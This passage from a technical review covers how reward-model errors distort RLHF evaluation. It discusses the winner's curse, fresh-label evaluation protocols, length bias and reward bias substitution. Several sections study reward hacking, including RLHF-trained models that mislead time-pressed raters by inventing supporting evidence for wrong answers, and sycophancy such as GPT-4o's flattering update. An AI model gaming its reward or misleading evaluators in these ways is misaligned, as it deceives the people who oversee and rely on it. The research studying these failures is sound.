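Experiments with several reward models support the same conclusion. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against groups of reward models and found that groups whose members had different pretraining seeds worked better than groups whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Some kinds of reward hacking persisted with both types of group because all the members made similar errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against the average judgement of four models from different developers. The reward curve was smoother than with one judge, but training still collapsed late in the run. In both experiments the policy was trained against the whole group, so a judge kept out of training might have detected some of the failures.

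### A good fit that fails at the chosen point

Shared errors can be large even when the model looks accurate on held-out data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows this with a single decision $t$ between 0 and 1, such as the size of a dose. The outcome rises steadily from 0 at $t = 0$ to a peak, then falls back to 0 at $t = 1$. The historical data contain every value of $t$ equally often, and an analyst fits a straight line through the origin.

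Put the peak at $t = 0.9$, with an outcome of 1. The least-squares slope is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[t\,Y]}{\mathbb{E}[t^2]} = \frac{1.9/6}{1/3} = 0.95.$$

The mean squared error is 0.0325, which means a typical error of 0.18. The line predicts the best outcome, 0.95, for the decision $t = 1$. The true outcome there is 0, so the whole predicted benefit is an error. Moving the peak to 0.99 makes the line look better, since it then explains 96% of the variation in outcomes, but the failure is slightly worse because the line predicts 0.995 at $t = 1$, where the true outcome is still 0.

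Splitting the data doesn't change the prediction here. The example assumes unlimited data without noise, so a separate sample gives the same fitted line. Correcting the prediction with held-out historical labels doesn't help either. The line slightly underestimates the average historical outcome, so the mean residual is +0.025, and adding it would raise the estimate to 0.975. Isotonic calibration reduces the error but leaves most of it, because the best-fitting non-decreasing curve is flat from $t = 0.68$ upwards and still predicts 0.76 at $t = 1$. By contrast, one true outcome measured at $t = 1$ would reveal the entire error.

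The cause is *misspecification*, meaning here that no straight line can match a curve that rises and then falls. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the steep drop is artificial, but argue that realistic problems with many variables offer more places for such errors. The earlier example of answer length failed in the same way, because it also used a straight line in place of a curve.

### How regularisation creates shared errors

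A more flexible model avoids misspecification but needs regularisation to keep it from fitting noise. Bastani and colleagues show that regularisation too can create errors that splitting the data does not remove, even when the model can represent the truth.

In their example, an agency sends refugees to location A or location B. Each person has a standard normal trait $x$, and the true outcome is $bx$ in both locations, with $b > 0$, so no assignment can improve the average outcome. The analyst's model has one coefficient for the trait's effect everywhere and another for its extra effect in B. The correct values are $b$ and 0.

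Almost everyone in the historical data went to B, so the data determine the sum of the two coefficients but barely constrain each one. Ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, gives $b/2$ and $b/2$ rather than $b$ and 0, because $b^2/4 + b^2/4$ is smaller than $b^2$. The fitted model is right about B but predicts $bx/2$ in A. With $b = 1$, a person with $x = -1$ has a predicted outcome of −1 in B and −0.5 in A, although the true outcome is −1 in both.

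The optimised policy sends everyone with a negative $x$ to A. This raises the average predicted outcome by

$$\frac{b}{2\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.20\,b,$$

while the true average stays the same. A second sample would lead ridge regression to divide the effect in the same way, so a separately fitted model would confirm the gain. The model also predicts held-out data well, since nearly all of those data come from B.

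If the share of people in A were fixed, enough data would eventually separate the two coefficients. The error persists in the proof because A becomes rarer as the sample grows. Preference data can be similarly sparse, because a kind of response that is rare before training contributes few comparisons. The reward model then has to extrapolate from more common responses to score it.

### The refugee-matching dispute

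Bastani and colleagues also tested a real application. In 2018, Kirk Bansak and co-authors proposed assigning refugees in the United States to the places where a model predicted they were most likely to find work. Bansak's team estimated the benefit with the same model that chose the assignments.

The simulation copied the main features of that study, with 43 locations, 33,000 past refugees for training and 1,000 new ones to assign. Each person's chance of employment was the average of a personal effect and a location effect. Every location was full, so moving people between locations could not change the expected employment rate. The model-based estimates still showed gains of around 60%, comparable to the 22% to 75% in the published studies of refugee matching. Boosted trees gave the largest false gains in the main set-up, but in other set-ups the other two types of model produced larger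 errors.

Refitting the evaluation model on resampled training data did not reliably reduce the false gain. The gain was at least as large as before with a regularised logistic regression, and it shrank but remained large with boosted trees. The resampled models shared the original training data, so the simulation did not test evaluation models fitted on completely separate data. The case against full splitting therefore rests on the two theoretical examples.

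Using the same model to choose a decision and to evaluate it is common in at least one field. Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* and found 55 papers that estimated a model, used it to optimise a decision and reported the improvement. In 53 of them, the reported improvement came from a model's predictions. Of those, 35 used exactly the same model for both optimisation and evaluation, and only four fitted a separate evaluation model on held-out data. The survey measures how many papers are exposed to the problem, but not how many of their reported gains are false.

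The simulation also does not show that the original refugee assignments were useless. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) re-estimated the benefit of those assignments from actual employment outcomes. This method relied on past assignments having been close to random, so that some people had happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them. The observed employment rate was 33.7%.

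| Method | Estimated gain, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own predictions | 13.2 | None |
| Importance weighting | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 |
| Doubly robust, with observed match rates as probabilities | 10.8 | 1.1 to 20.6 |

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original results. Their estimates make it unlikely that the entire gain was false, and the intervals for several variants that pooled small locations excluded zero. But the intervals are so wide that half of the original gain could be an error. On newer data, the model estimated a gain of 8.4 points, while importance weighting estimated 4.3, with an interval from −7.0 to 15.7.

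They also explain why regularisation might have made the original estimate too low. If a model detects real differences between locations but shrinks them towards zero, it can produce good assignments and still underestimate their benefit. In the ridge example, shrinkage instead created a difference that did not exist. The direction of the bias depends on the problem, so analysts cannot assume that a regularised model's estimates will err on the low side.

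The two papers agree that splitting works when the policy is learned from one part of the data and the other part supplies real outcomes with known assignment probabilities. The doubly robust estimator is then unbiased, even if the predictive model is poor. This depends on the held-out outcomes, so a second model's predictions cannot replace them. As the previous section showed, importance weights are usually too unstable for long text, so evaluators of language models have to collect outcomes from the new policy itself.

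### The value of which policy?

Evaluators need to decide what to estimate before they collect labels. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares an option's estimated value with two different true values. Suppose checkpoint A of a policy has a true value of 0.70 and checkpoint B has 0.65, but a noisy evaluation gives them 0.68 and 0.74, so the developers choose B.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
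|---|---|---|
| Overstatement of the chosen checkpoint's value | 0.74 − 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Overstatement of the best checkpoint's value | 0.74 − 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Regret, the value lost by choosing B | 0.70 − 0.65 | 0.05 |

Regret is always the difference between the two overstatements, so a correction that works for one quantity can work badly for another. In simulations, Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting was best at reducing bias when the options were similar, but the uncorrected estimate was better when one option was clearly superior. When the goal is to choose an option rather than estimate its value, they recommend using all the data.

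Another possible target is the training procedure. Developers comparing two training methods want to know how good a policy each method produces on average, over new data and random seeds, while developers about to release a model want to know how good that particular model is. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* for systems that search for better prompts.

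The SIREN method starts after the search has ended, with a fixed shortlist of prompts. It repeatedly splits a separate pool of test questions into two parts, uses one part to weight the prompts by their scores, and measures the weighted average score on the other. The confidence interval covers uncertainty in both steps. In the main experiments, however, the weights are nearly equal. Two prompts that score 0.80 and 0.60 get weights of 0.55 and 0.45, which gives an average of 0.71. This average estimates the performance of a system that picks a prompt at random with those weights, and it can be well below the best prompt's score. The guarantees treat the search as finished, so they don't cover what would happen if developers ran it again.

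Cross-fitting can estimate the value of a training procedure, but only with a lot of extra training. Suppose developers divide their preference labels into five folds and fit five reward models, each without one fold. If they then train a single policy against a reward model fitted on all the labels, no fold is independent of that policy. To restore independence, they would have to train five policies, each against a reward model that omitted a different fold.

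Even then, the labels in the omitted fold are for responses from the reference policy, so each new policy still needs labels on its own responses or usable importance weights. The final result would be an average over five policies, each trained on 80% of the labels, and the developers may not plan to release any of them. Labeling a trained model's responses directly is a much cheaper way to judge that one model.

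### A protocol with fresh labels

The following procedure gives a valid estimate for one policy, regardless of how developers trained it:

1. Freeze the policy, including its system prompt, sampling settings and any best-of-n step. Freeze the reward model and its calibration curve too.
2. Draw new prompts from the intended use. Exclude any that served to fit the reward model, train the policy or choose a checkpoint.
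3. Generate a response to each prompt and score it.
4. Select a random subset for labelling, with its size fixed in advance.
5. Hide the scores and the name of the policy from the raters. To measure a gain, mix in responses from the reference policy.
6. Add the mean residual to the average score, and calculate the interval from the variation in both.
7. If several checkpoints are competing, choose between them on one batch of labels and evaluate the winner on another.

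Once the policy and the score are frozen, new prompts and responses are independent of everything that happened in training. Their mean residual is therefore an unbiased estimate of $-B(\pi)$, whether the distortion came from noise, misspecification or regularisation.

The final batch of labels matters because choosing the checkpoint with the highest estimate reintroduces the optimiser's curse, even with perfect labels. Suppose developers have 1,000 labels and five equally good checkpoints, and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.40. If they use 100 labels on each checkpoint, each estimate has a standard error of 0.04, and the highest of the five is too high by 0.047 on average. If they then use the other 500 labels on the chosen checkpoint, those labels alone give an unbiased estimate with a 95% interval of ± 0.035.

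The final batch can serve this purpose only once. If developers see a disappointing result, adjust the training, and test again on the same prompts, the batch has become part of the selection. Adding its labels to the next reward model's training data has the same effect.

### How much repeated checks inflate a result

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect of such reuse. Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions and bank customers' requests and for solving mathematics problems. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small selection set, which was the same in every round. The paper measured real accuracy on 600 questions never used for selection.

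The tasks had known answers and no reward model, so reward-model error could not have caused the inflation. With 16 selection questions, the loop's final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points, depending on the task and model. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

The inflation grows over rounds, but more slowly than errors from separate tests would add up. With 16 questions, the score overstated the gains of rewrites accepted in the first round by 9.1 points on average. Late in the run, it overstated the gain over the starting instruction by 13.6 points. Hu and Tang suggest that once an instruction gets a lucky score, later candidates have to beat that inflated score, which limits further inflation but may also block real improvements. They did not isolate this mechanism.

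Most rewrites after the first round were harmful, which makes acceptance more misleading. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by $e$ and the measurement noise is normal with standard deviation $e$. The measurement is unbiased before selection, but the loop accepts the rewrite only if the noise exceeds $e$. Among accepted rewrites the noise averages $1.53e$, so the harmful rewrite appears to raise accuracy by $0.53e$ on average.

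Existing prompt-optimisation software had the same problem. Hu and Tang ran one such program, GEPA, with a strong starting prompt and 16 validation questions. It reported improvements of 25 points on each of the two classification tasks, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points. Stricter rules for accepting a change to the prompt did not reliably improve the final accuracy of complete runs.

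A fresh audit, which scored the first and the latest instruction on 64 unused questions, removed the average bias in the reported gains. The typical error was 5.7 points with the audit, compared with 15.5 without it. Many of the gains were no larger than this remaining error, and Hu and Tang estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

These experiments changed only the instructions, while reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, which gives the model many more ways to adapt. The size of the inflation may differ as a result, but the reason for keeping the last batch unused is the same.

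### Training a policy that old labels can verify

If new labels are impossible to get, developers can choose a policy whose improvement the existing data are able to confirm. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, trade the expected improvement against its expected *z-score*, the improvement divided by its standard error. They keep the test outcomes out of training and evaluate the finished policy by importance weighting:

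$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i\,(w_i - 1).$$

A simple case shows the trade-off. Suppose the true outcome is standard normal under the old policy, and training raises its mean by $\delta$ without changing its spread. The KL divergence is then $\delta^2/2$, and each labelled response contributes a variance of $e^{\delta^2}(1 + 4\delta^2) - 1 - 3\delta^2$. With 400 old labels:

| True gain $\delta$ | KL divergence (nats) | Standard error | Gain divided by standard error |
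|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.05 | 11.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.51 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 27.4 | 0.1 |

A significance test requires a ratio of about 2. A gain of 1 would easily pass, but a gain of 2 usually would not, even though the policy is better.

Bastani and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest expected z-score stays close to the old one and makes a small improvement that is easy to confirm. It changes the old policy most where the predicted benefit is large and outcomes vary little. It also chooses at random between options, because a deterministic policy would discard much of the old data. If the predictions behind the policy are wrong, the test remains valid but is less likely to find an improvement.

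This approach suits decisions with a few options. It is much less useful for language models after full reinforcement learning, which can move a policy by tens or hundreds of nats.

### When training exploits the raters' mistakes

The fresh-label protocol assumes that the labels are the true outcomes. If a rater's verdict $H$ can differ from the truth $Y$, it is only a proxy, like the gold reward model described earlier, and the labels can be used to estimate only the average of $f - H$. Since the reward model learned from similar raters, training may also increase $H - Y$, and the protocol would not detect that increase with any number of labels.

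Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect on tasks with known answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then judged whether each output was correct, with three minutes per question and ten minutes per program. Correctness barely changed after training, but approval rose:

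| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | From 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | From 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests as the reward | 14.3 points | Rose by 18.3 points |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, calculated on tasks the model got wrong both before and after training. The trained models invented supporting evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. An evaluation with fresh labels from these raters would have shown an improvement of 6 to 14 points when there was almost none.

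Later work casts doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the story questions never received the story. The policy received such a short extract that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. Training could therefore reward persuasive arguments but could do little to reward correct ones. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short.

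Chandna and colleagues reran the story task with the general reward model, this time using the full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward and the true outcome increased together. With the shortened stories and the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the true outcome still did not fall as the reward rose, so missing information alone does not explain the original pattern. They tested only this setting and did not repeat the human study.

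The original human judgements are still evidence that raters short of time can accept more wrong answers after training, but they are weak evidence that this usually happens, because the set-up made correct answers almost impossible to learn. The corrected experiment suggests that the risk is lower when the policy can learn to earn reward by answering correctly. The risk may remain high on tasks where the policy can't find the right answer but can still sound convincing.

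Other evidence suggests that human preferences contain errors a policy can learn. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises a study of Anthropic's preference data in which people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's existing beliefs. Optimising against models of those preferences sometimes made answers less truthful. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives conditions under which preference data bias the reward and shift the policy's behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. Chandna and colleagues caution that the known failures in released products came from optimising for feedback from users, who differ from paid annotators.

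To measure rater error, evaluators need a more reliable source of outcomes, such as experts without a time limit, unit tests or an answer key. They can then apply the residual correction twice, first for the reward model's error and then for the raters' error. Suppose a policy's average score is 0.80 and the mean residual on 400 ordinary labels is −0.05. Experts then check 100 further responses that ordinary raters have also judged, and the experts' verdicts are 0.10 lower on average than the raters'. The corrected value is $0.80 - 0.05 - 0.10 = 0.65$.

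The extra labels from ordinary raters may save very little expert time. If the raters wrongly accept 15% of the responses and wrongly reject 5%, the difference between a rater's verdict and an expert's has a standard deviation of 0.44. With a residual standard deviation of 0.40 for the ordinary labels, the combined estimate has a standard error of 0.048, the same as the 100 expert labels would give alone. The experts also need to check the trained policy's responses, because the raters may make far fewer errors on earlier responses.

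Experts' random mistakes average out in the mean residual, but Afrin and Shihab prove that these mistakes inflate the estimated variance of the judges' shared error. They show how to remove this effect with two reference sources whose errors are independent, ideally sources of different kinds, such as a program that checks answers and a judge kept out of training. If both sources overrate the same responses, comparing them won't reveal that error, just as comparing the reward models in a panel won't reveal an error they share.

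## Which features of a response cause the distortion?

Evaluators can use fresh labels to measure how much a reward model overstates a policy's quality. To fix the reward model, developers also need to know which features of a response it overrates. People usually suspect length, because reward models tend to score long answers highly and policies trained against these models tend to write longer answers. But long answers may also be better, so a high score for one is not necessarily a mistake.

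### Association, causal effect and excess effect

Suppose evaluators sort answers into long and short. They use calibrated scores $f$, which are on the same scale as the true outcome $Y$. Let $y(1)$ be a long version of an answer and $y(0)$ a short version that is otherwise identical.

| Quantity | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association of length with the score | $\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{long}] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{short}]$ | 0.30 |
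| Causal effect of length on the score | $\mathbb{E}[f(x, y(1)) - f(x, y(0))]$ | 0.12 |
| Causal effect of length on the true outcome | $\mathbb{E}[Y(x, y(1)) - Y(x, y(0))]$ | 0.05 |
| Excess effect | Effect on the score minus effect on the outcome | 0.07 |

In this example, long answers score 0.30 higher partly because they also tend to be more accurate. Lengthening an answer without changing anything else adds only 0.12 to its score. Readers get 0.05 of value from the extra length, so the bias is the remaining 0.07.

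The excess effect is the causal effect of length on the reward model's error, $f - Y$, so it determines how much a given change in length adds to the distortion $B$. If training raises the share of long answers from 50% to 90% and changes nothing else, length adds $0.4 \times 0.07 = 0.028$ to $B$.

Confusing these quantities leads to bad corrections. If developers subtract 0.12 from the score of every long answer, they remove the effect of length entirely and underrate long answers by 0.05 relative to short ones. If they subtract the whole association of 0.30, they underrate long answers by 0.23, a larger error than the one they meant to fix.

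The association still helps predict what training will do. The covariance formula given earlier implies that training lengthens answers whenever longer responses to the same prompt tend to score higher. This can happen even if length has no causal effect on the score, for example because accurate answers happen to be long.

### Rewriting each response twice

No dataset contains pairs of answers that differ only in length, so *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) has a language model rewrite answers to change a single feature. It uses these rewrites to estimate the feature's causal effect on the reward model's score. However, the rewriter also changes other things. GPT-4o, for instance, corrects typos even when told to change only the target feature.

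RATE deals with this by rewriting each response twice:

1. Label each response as having the feature or not, for example as long or short.
2. Ask a language model to switch the feature and change nothing else, so that a long answer becomes short.
3. Ask it to switch the feature back, so that the short version becomes long again.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the version without the feature from the score of the version with it. The original response's score plays no part.
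5. Average these differences over all responses.

If $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ is a rewrite of $y$ with the feature set to $w$, a long answer contributes

$$f\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - f\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big).$$

Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review begins with a vowel, a feature that should have no effect. They added typos to the reviews that began with one. One such review had a score of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. The second rewrite began with a vowel again but kept the corrected spelling, and it also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. Across the dataset, the error of single rewrites grew as the researchers added more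 typos, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased under two conditions. The rewriter's side effects must have the same distribution in both directions, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of everything else. The side effects then contribute the same average amount to both rewrites and cancel.

The condition about direction is harder to meet for length. A model that shortens an answer drops details, and when it lengthens the answer again it has to add new ones, some of which may be invented. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers with invented details, the estimate attributes that effect to length. "Longer" is also ambiguous, since a rewriter can add repetition, examples or caveats. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the instruction determines which feature the method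 measures, and that judging the quality of the rewrites is subjective.

A second test measured the effect of length, using a sentiment classifier as the reward model. The classifier should respond only to how positive a text is. The researchers selected film reviews so that length was increasingly correlated with positive sentiment. The naive estimate, which compares the average scores of long and short reviews, rose with this correlation. RATE's estimate stayed near zero, even when every long review was positive and every short one negative.

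On several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. They also examined a reward model designed to remove length bias and other faults from an earlier one. By RATE's estimate, the improvement was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

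This finding concerns the causal effect on the score, not the excess effect. If the extra words don't benefit readers, even a small causal effect is entirely bias. RATE's published estimates are also in units of the score's spread, so nobody can subtract a human benefit from them directly.

### Audits that add human votes

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, come closer to measuring the excess. They used RATE's double rewrites to create pairs of responses that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs per feature and compared the majority votes with the preferences of four reward models and three language-model judges.

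*Skew* is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature. Subtracting the human skew from a model's skew gives the model's excess preference for the feature, measured in votes rather than outcomes. For the reward models, the absolute difference averaged 20.5 percentage points across the five features.

Reward models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, which indicates a strong causal effect, but people preferred lists about equally often, so there was almost no excess over human preference. Language-model judges chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people, while reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. Reward models preferred the version with jargon or vague language much more often than people did, and they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs.

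The reward models scored the wordier version higher in 60.1% of pairs. This effect is modest, in line with RATE's finding, but the wordier versions contained mostly padding. The language-model judges' choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also report that the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs overall. This rate does not measure bias. If a reward model and the human majority each chose the flattering version half the time, independently of each other, they would disagree on half of the pairs even though the model had no excess preference for flattery.

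The training data may explain some of the excess. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, annotators chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's preferences and −0.12 with human preferences. The reward models may have exaggerated mild patterns in the data.

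These numbers are rough. With 100 pairs, a rate near one half has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Most of the votes came from paid online workers, and a majority vote does not measure the true outcome if the raters share the reward model's weaknesses.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) summarises several other audits. Leng and co-authors (2025) found that reward models gave higher scores to otherwise identical responses that stated higher confidence. Fein and co-authors (2026) found that reward models can score a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one, and that they are sensitive to the writing style of particular language models. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies length and formatting, the top-ranked reward model chose the better answer in 89.0% of pairs when style favoured it, but in only 46.6%, below chance, when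 style favoured the worse answer.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy searched for less obvious biases in a reward model from the Skywork family, using rewrites that kept the length constant. Of 17 candidate features, the reward model favoured 10 that a strong language-model judge counted against a response. These included triple spaces between words and a fabricated quotation from a named official. Like a comparison with a gold reward model, this method would miss any errors that the judge shared with the reward model being tested.

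### Regression instead of rewriting

Evaluators can avoid rewrites by measuring many features of existing responses and using regression to separate their effects. With labelled responses, they can estimate the excess effect directly by taking the error $\varepsilon = f - Y$ as the quantity to explain. Let $W$ be length and $Z$ the other measured features. The cross-fitted version predicts $\varepsilon$ from $Z$ and $W$ from $Z$, always using models fitted on other folds, and then relates what is left of the error to what is left of length:

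$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i \big(W_i - \hat m(Z_i)\big)\big(\varepsilon_i - \hat\ell(Z_i)\big)}{\sum_i \big(W_i - \hat m(Z_i)\big)^2},$$

where $\hat m$ predicts length and $\hat\ell$ predicts the error.

This takes many labels. Suppose half of 400 labelled answers are long, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.40, and $Z$ is unrelated to length. The standard error is then $0.40/(0.5 \times \sqrt{400}) = 0.04$, which gives a 95% interval of ± 0.08. That is too wide to distinguish an excess of 0.07 from zero. Narrowing the interval to ± 0.03 would take about 2,700 labels, and more if the other features predict length.

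The main risk is confounding by a feature missing from $Z$. Suppose long answers are 30 percentage points more likely to contain an invented citation, and each invented citation raises the error by 0.20. If $Z$ leaves out citations, the regression adds $0.3 \times 0.20 = 0.06$ to the apparent excess effect of length. Neither cross-fitting nor more labels would remove this bias. But a missing feature doesn't cause this bias if the reward model scores it correctly. For example, if including a worked example in a response adds 0.20 to both the score and the outcome, the error doesn't change.

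Including too much in $Z$ also causes problems. Long answers may be better because they contain more facts, so adjusting for the number of facts removes part of the effect of length. If $Z$ describes the text so fully that it determines the length, no two answers with the same $Z$ differ in length, so the effect of length can't be estimated by comparing them.

An analysis by Lamparth and colleagues shows how much the controls matter. It covered 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were 73 characters shorter on average when the regression controlled for differences between models, and 125 characters shorter when it also controlled for differences between prompts. When the researchers related length to a verdict that each model had given separately, the estimate was +9, −15 or +17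 characters depending on the controls, and only the +17 was statistically significant.

A reward model's measured reliance on a feature also depends on which responses are used. Lamparth and colleagues give a mathematical example in which a straight-line regression puts the same model's reliance on a feature at 1.00 on one set of responses and −1.40 on another, because the score is a curved function of the feature. Corrections based on the two sets would adjust the score for that feature in opposite directions. They stress that such coefficients measure association, and that interpreting them causally requires interventions or assumptions that preference data cannot justify.

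### What happened when training penalised length

If developers penalise length, the policy may instead exploit another feature that the reward model overrates. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. They subtracted $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens from each response's score and ran four random seeds for each $\lambda$ value (0, 4 and 8). They then tested the trained models on TriviaQA, general-knowledge questions that the model answers in its own words while stating its confidence, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

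| | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended. It also made the policy slightly more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA. Training without the penalty had neither effect, so the penalty was responsible. MMLU accuracy stayed about the same, and there was no significant change in how often the policy abandoned its answers under pressure from the user.

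Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty shifted optimisation from length to confidence. Reward models favour confident wording, and penalising length discourages hedging. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the penalty did harm. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but falling accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that increase and rising confidence for 0.04. The penalty may therefore have damaged the answers directly and raised confidence only as a side effect. The researchers did not measure refusals or test whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence after they added the penalty.

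The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one training set. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at the highest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Miao and co-authors had earlier tested the same kind of penalty on three other policies with a different reward model. Quality still declined late in training, but they described excessive refusal, not overconfidence.

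### Why a fixed test set cannot identify substitution

Lamparth and colleagues classify the result of a correction by comparing a policy optimised against the original reward model with one optimised against the corrected version. They call a feature *spurious* if it doesn't help predict the true outcome once we know the other features.

| True outcome | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
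|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They prove that measurements on a fixed set of test responses cannot reliably distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if evaluators know the true outcome of every response in the set.

The proof uses responses with three features, which we can call length $L$, confidence $C$ and quality $Q$. The true outcome is $Q$, the original score is $L + C + Q$, and the correction removes $L$. In the test set, the features are independent standard normal variables. Under the reference policy, each feature is still standard normal, but length may be correlated with the other two.

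By the covariance formula, including $L$ in the score raises the mean of every other feature by its correlation with length, divided by the KL penalty $\beta$. The correction removes that increase. With $\beta = 1$, four reference policies give four different results:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true outcome | Result |
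|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row uses the same reward model, correction and test set, so any benchmark number calculated from them must also be the same. But the correction helps two of the policies and harms the other two.

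The label "substitution" is odd here, because confidence falls in both rows where it changes. The definition counts any change in a spurious feature, even a welcome one. But if the correlation between length and confidence is changed from 0.5 to −0.5, confidence rises by 0.5, as it did in the experiment, and the proof still holds.

The theorem also requires a test set that does not come from the reference policy, as is usual with public benchmarks. If the test responses do come from that policy, evaluators who know $\beta$ and the true outcome of each response can weight each response by $\exp(f/\beta)$ to estimate how a policy trained against the score would perform. They can do this for both versions of the score and compare the results. Like other importance weights, these fail when training favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

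Corrections often also change the spread of the scores, which ranking accuracy doesn't measure. Halving every gap between scores leaves the rankings unchanged but affects training in the same way as doubling the KL penalty. A policy trained on the corrected score may then look less biased only because it was optimised less.

### What measurements on the optimised policy require

A companion theorem shows that evaluators can always identify the correct case if they know the average true outcome and the average of every spurious feature under both optimised policies. The proof is short because these quantities define the cases.

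In practice, this requires a measure of the true outcome on both policies' responses, such as fresh labels, and a complete list of spurious features. If the list omits confidence, evaluators cannot tell harmful substitution from overcorrection, or a contaminated success from a clean one. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that a finite list can rule out substitution only among the features on it. Comparing averages also misses changes that leave the mean the same, and with limited data, evaluators must decide how small a change to treat as zero.

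Sorting features into spurious and relevant is difficult. Length, for example, has some real value, so it usually counts as relevant under the definition, and a shift towards longer answers would not register as substitution.

Developers who have true outcomes for both policies already know whether the correction helped, so they can decide whether to keep it. The list of features helps them understand why it did or didn't help and choose what to fix next. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and flattery, and repeating the test with a second reference policy.

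When a correction lowers the true outcome, they suggest trying several fractions of it. If some fraction improves the outcome, the full correction was too strong. In the opening example, the right amount to remove is 0.07, not the full 0.12. If no fraction helps, the correction probably removed useful information.

### Published corrections, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two published corrections for length bias on five reward models. One, by Huang and co-authors, fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. The other, by Fein and co-authors, removes the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long responses from short ones. Three of the researchers on the re-test had also helped develop the activation method.

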